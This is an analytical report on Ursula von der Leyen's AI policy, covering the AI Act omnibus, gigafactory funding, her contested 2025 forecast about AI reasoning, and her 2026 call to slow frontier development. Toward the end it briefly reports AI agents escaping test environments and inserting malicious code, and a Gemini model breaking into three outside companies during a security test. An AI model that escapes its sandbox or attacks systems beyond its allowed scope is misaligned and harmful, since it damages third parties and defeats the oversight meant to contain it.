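The two institutions also made the package stricter in places. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring companies to list systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules in a public register, but the legislators kept that requirement. They also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

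The Commission gave practical reasons. The European standards bodies were late, and without standards a company selling recruitment software would have had to guess what the law's requirements on accuracy or human oversight meant. Many member states had not set up their authorities either. Campaigners, including Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, argued that the omnibus served industry.

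The order of events partly supports the critics. Warso points out that the investors behind the €150 billion had made their pledge conditional on "streamlining and simplifying" the rules. Von der Leyen welcomed the pledge moments after promising to cut red tape. In July 2025 the same AI Champions Initiative published a letter from dozens of European chief executives asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but it proposed one four months later.

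However, the companies got less than they had asked for. Their letter also covered the rules for general-purpose models, which stayed in force, and the rules for the listed high-risk uses were delayed by sixteen months. The makers of the most powerful models, most of them American, therefore gained less from the omnibus than European companies that sell or use high-risk systems. The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, but they do not explain why the Commission also wanted to drop the registration duty. The charge that it was simply doing companies a favour is more convincing there.

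### A European AI, or Europeans using AI

Von der Leyen has given two reasons for spending money on AI. The first is that Europe needs its own advanced models. In her September 2025 State of the Union address, she said that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and presented the gigafactories as the way to get it. The second is that Europe can do well by using AI widely, whoever builds it.

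The second idea was behind her "AI first" strategy. In October 2025 the Commission published the Apply AI Strategy, in which it asked companies and public bodies to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make a strategic decision, while weighing its risks. Von der Leyen said she wanted this mindset in sectors from healthcare to car-making. The Commission promised a modest sum of about €1 billion, again mainly from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. Warso found that in 2018 the Commission had already set a goal of investing at least that much in AI every year.

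The case for independence became more concrete in June 2026, after Europe lost access to Anthropic's newest models. Von der Leyen appealed to the other leaders at the G7 summit in Evian. Gigafactories alone would not have solved this problem. They provide the computing power to train a model, but a European developer must also be able to build one good enough to replace those Europe lost. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, has not kept pace with its American and Chinese rivals, according to ABC News.

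Three months later, in her 2026 State of the Union address, she argued that Europe could gain the most from frontier AI without building it. This was partly a retreat from the year before, although she had said something similar at the Paris summit, where she argued that using AI in industry "should be Europe's focus" and then announced computing centres for training very large models. The argument is reasonable, since a factory or hospital can benefit from a model wherever it was trained. However, it depends on Europe having reliable access to the models, which Evian had just shown it did not have.

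On 13 November 2026 the EU's leaders met in Dublin for their first full discussion of AI. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that von der Leyen said at a press conference afterwards that the seven gigafactories should mobilise around €30 billion, the same figure as in July, and that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider technological sovereignty. News agencies disagreed about what the €500 billion covered. Anadolu Ajansı's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor* tied it to independence in AI specifically. According to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), it included computing power and Europe's own top models, so she had not given up on building them.

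This is two and a half times the InvestAI total, which was far from delivered. She said the €500 billion would come from private investors and the next EU budget. Even if the governments accepted all of the €54.8 billion the Commission proposed for digital technology, and put all of it towards the €500 billion, it would cover about a ninth. She promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting.

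She had also promised initiatives on industrial AI for November, but it is not clear that they arrived on time. The Commission had scheduled a summit on the use of AI for 17 November. On 30 November, NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported that the Commission had received a "blueprint" for closing the gap with the United States and China. The €500bn in the headline suggests that the blueprint had more to do with her Dublin figure than with a separate programme for industry.

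## Was she right that AI would soon approach human reasoning, and whose word did she take?

Von der Leyen made her boldest prediction about AI in a speech on the EU's budget on 20 May 2025, three months after the Paris summit. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

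She was arguing for a more flexible budget. By her figures, the EU allocates 90% of its seven-year budget at the start. The tools for redirecting money later amount to less than 4% of the budget. AI was her first example of something planners in 2019 and 2020 could not have foreseen, followed by natural disasters. Her argument did not depend on the date she gave, only on expectations about AI having changed a great deal since 2020, which they had. Just after making a one-year forecast, she said, oddly, that it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

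Von der Leyen had been more careful in February, when she told the Paris summit that "some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In the later speech she gave nearly the same timing but said "we expect", presenting as the Commission's own a view she had earlier attributed to others.

Von der Leyen said AI would "approach" human reasoning, but she did not say how closely or at which tasks. Some press reports overstated her claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported her as saying that AI would "reach human-level reasoning" by the next year, but a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it. Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, treated the remark as a claim about AI that surpasses humans, though von der Leyen did not mention superintelligence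 in the speech.

### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group in Dublin, published an open letter asking her to retract the remark. It had 73 signatories at first, from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later it had more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists the signatories' fields as computer science, cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics.

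The ICCL had used a freedom of information request to find out where the prediction came from, and Combs reports that the Commission eventually handed over its sources and quotations. The signatories said these were statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In their letter, quoted at length in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they called the statements "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They argued that by repeating such claims without an independent check, she was damaging Europe's scientific credibility and adding to a speculative bubble. They also complained that the claims lacked "formal proof", but no forecast about a technology can meet that standard.

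Besides a retraction, the signatories wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims about AI more carefully and to seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Kris Shrishak, an ICCL fellow who signed the letter, told RTÉ that the Commission otherwise risked "proposing harmful policies, wasting public funds and being complicit in AI harms".

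Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, gave examples of how this might happen. Their best one is the AI Continent plan of April 2025, in which the Commission wrote that it expected the next frontier models "to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Such an assumption can influence spending much more when it is in a policy document than when it is in a speech.

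Their other examples are less convincing. They mention the Commission's text generator, GPT@EC, which they say costs about €7 million over three years, but its usefulness to officials has little to do with how well AI will reason next year. The EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years depends more on expectations of rapid progress, and it could be costly. Shrishak and Birhane note that data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Even here, they do not show that the three executives' statements led to the plan.

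The Commission did not retract the remark. A spokesperson told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that planners should prepare for different scenarios rather than tie themselves to forecasts made five or ten years ago. This was a fair summary of her argument about the budget, but not of her remark, "Now we expect this to happen already next year," which is a prediction. The spokesperson also did not explain why the Commission had trusted three people who sell AI or the chips for it.

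### What the evidence supported in May 2025

The remark was poorly supported when she made it. Even Amodei had been more cautious in public, writing in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Von der Leyen repeated the early date without his caveat.

Better sources were available. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. Outperforming people at every task is a much higher bar than approaching human reasoning, so the survey does not contradict her. But it does show that a date around 2050 was not just an outdated idea from the last budget talks. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 recorded that experts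 disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

Test results were mixed too. In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few coloured grids that change according to a hidden rule, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 an early version of o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, scored above 75% on the first edition, on which AI systems had done badly for years. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as her speech, reported that o3 scored 3% on the harder second edition. A careful adviser could have told her that AI reasoning was improving very fast and that some experts expected it to approach the human level within a year or two. That is close to what she had said in Paris.

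The signatories were right about her sources but went too far in dismissing the executives' statements as marketing. Amodei and Altman had seen models that their companies had not released, so they knew things that most academics did not. They also had a strong interest in making those models sound impressive. The sensible response would have been to ask for the results behind their predictions and have independent scientists check them.

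### What happened in 2026

*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ARC Prize organisers as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 by November 2026. Such a score can overstate general ability, because developers had eighteen months to train models on similar puzzles.

That doubt does not apply to previously unsolved mathematical problems. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard had been open since the late 1970s. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question in the study of shapes, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Software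 can check both proofs line by line.

All these tasks have answers that someone can verify, which also makes them easier to train for, because a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Many decisions have no answer key. If a hospital is deciding whether to merge two departments, it may take years to find out whether the advice it got was good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

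Taken literally, her prediction came true. In mathematics, AI did more than approach human reasoning, since it solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Some reporters attributed a stronger claim to her, that AI would reach the human level in general, which is still in dispute because of the open-ended tasks. The signatories were fair to call her statement "unscientific", but their description of it as "inaccurate" has not held up well. The Commission's spokesperson, who played the prediction down after six months, was also too cautious.

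Her method was still unsound. She was right because the executives she relied on were right, and she had no independent evidence that would have warned her otherwise.

### The call to pace the frontier

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen again relied on the chief executives, this time openly. Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* that she warned of AI-powered hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing dangers from self-improving models. She cited recent cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and inserting malicious code.

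She told the Parliament that the heads of the leading AI companies now wanted to slow work on "self-recursive models", by which she apparently meant models that help build their own successors. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

She was referring to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. According to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026), Amodei urged competing companies to improve their models more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. He also wanted them to ask the US government for an antitrust exemption, since competitors who agree to slow down together could be breaking the law. Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

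Her own proposal was much smaller than his. She promised to "invite the main frontier labs for a discussion" on how the EU could support the industry's efforts to pace frontier AI development, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The Commission would not set the pace itself, and she proposed no legal limit on training or on self-improving models. The discussion could still be useful, because the Commission enforces EU competition law and could tell the labs what kind of joint slowdown would be legal in Europe.

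The second part of the plan was cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on testing models, verification, early warning and AI security. Verification matters because each lab would want proof that its rivals were slowing down too. The European Commission promised to "continue working" with partners on these subjects in *State of the Union 2026* (2026), its list of initiatives from the speech, so at least some of this was not new. At Bletchley Park three years earlier, von der Leyen had asked for shared testing standards and an international alert system.

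The incidents gave her good reason to worry about hacking. Two days later, Google disclosed another one, in which one of its Gemini models broke into three outside companies during a cybersecurity test by looking up information online and guessing login details. Soares writes that the model believed the companies were within the scope of the test.

Campaigners were divided. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had welcomed her extinction warning in 2023, told Soares and Jahangir that she had been "unusually direct" about the risks. But he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under meaningful human control. The AI Office could partly close the evaluation gap with its existing powers, because it has been able to test models itself since August 2026.

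Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to loosen its digital rules. He was referring to the AI omnibus, which did not change the duties on frontier models, so his criticism applies better to her record on high-risk uses than to the dangers she described in this speech.

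Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) found a mixed response among members of the European Parliament. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, and they had a point about the speed of development, which was the subject of her appeal. The AI Act applies to the models these developers sell in the EU, but a company can train a more powerful model in the United States and use it internally for months before selling it to anyone.

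Shutting a model out of the European market would also hurt Europeans. US authorities had made Anthropic block access to its newest models before von der Leyen spoke at Evian in June. With Amodei in the audience, she argued that Europe's citizens and companies should be able to "safely use the best AI models", Hürriyet Daily News reported.

### Executives who warn about their own products

The scientists objected in 2025 that she had repeated executives' claims about their own technology without checking them. Their objection is weaker when the executives are asking for limits, because a company that describes its work as too dangerous to continue at full speed invites regulation and may lose business. Predictions of rapid progress, by contrast, help Nvidia sell chips and AI companies raise money.

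But a slowdown might hurt the leading labs less than it seems. If all competitors slow down together, the leaders stay ahead, and the antitrust exemption would let them coordinate the slowdown legally. Warnings can also serve the companies' interests, as Kayser-Bril argued about the extinction statement.

Von der Leyen was also selective about whom she listened to. Huang was one of the three executives behind her 2025 prediction, but The News International reported that he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that labs already have an incentive to be careful because they face liability if their models cause harm. Both men had commercial reasons to oppose it, but the executives she agreed with had commercial reasons for their views too. She did not explain why the Commission should believe Huang about AI's progress but not about the slowdown.

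The two speeches differ most in how much evidence there was beyond the executives' statements. In May 2025 the Commission could point to little else. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, and the UN's scientific panel had reported that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. This was enough to justify her warning about hacking without relying on Amodei. She depended much more on the companies for what she said about self-improving models, because they do that work in private. The scientists' advice from 2025 still applies there, and one way to follow it would be to put outside evaluators inside the labs, as Amodei himself proposed.

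It is unclear whether her meeting with the labs has taken place. Stanciuc noted that she gave no date and did not name the companies she would invite. The EU's leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November, and Stanciuc reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, briefed them there. Xinhua's summit report, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), does not mention a meeting with the frontier labs. The leaders plan to discuss AI again in February 2027.

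Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the likeliest guests, may soon face formal Commission proceedings over the summer's incidents. On 4 December the Russian state outlet Vesti relayed a Bloomberg report of the plan in *В Европе расследуют атаки "взбесившихся" ИИ-агентов* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings in December, but said the decision could slip to January.
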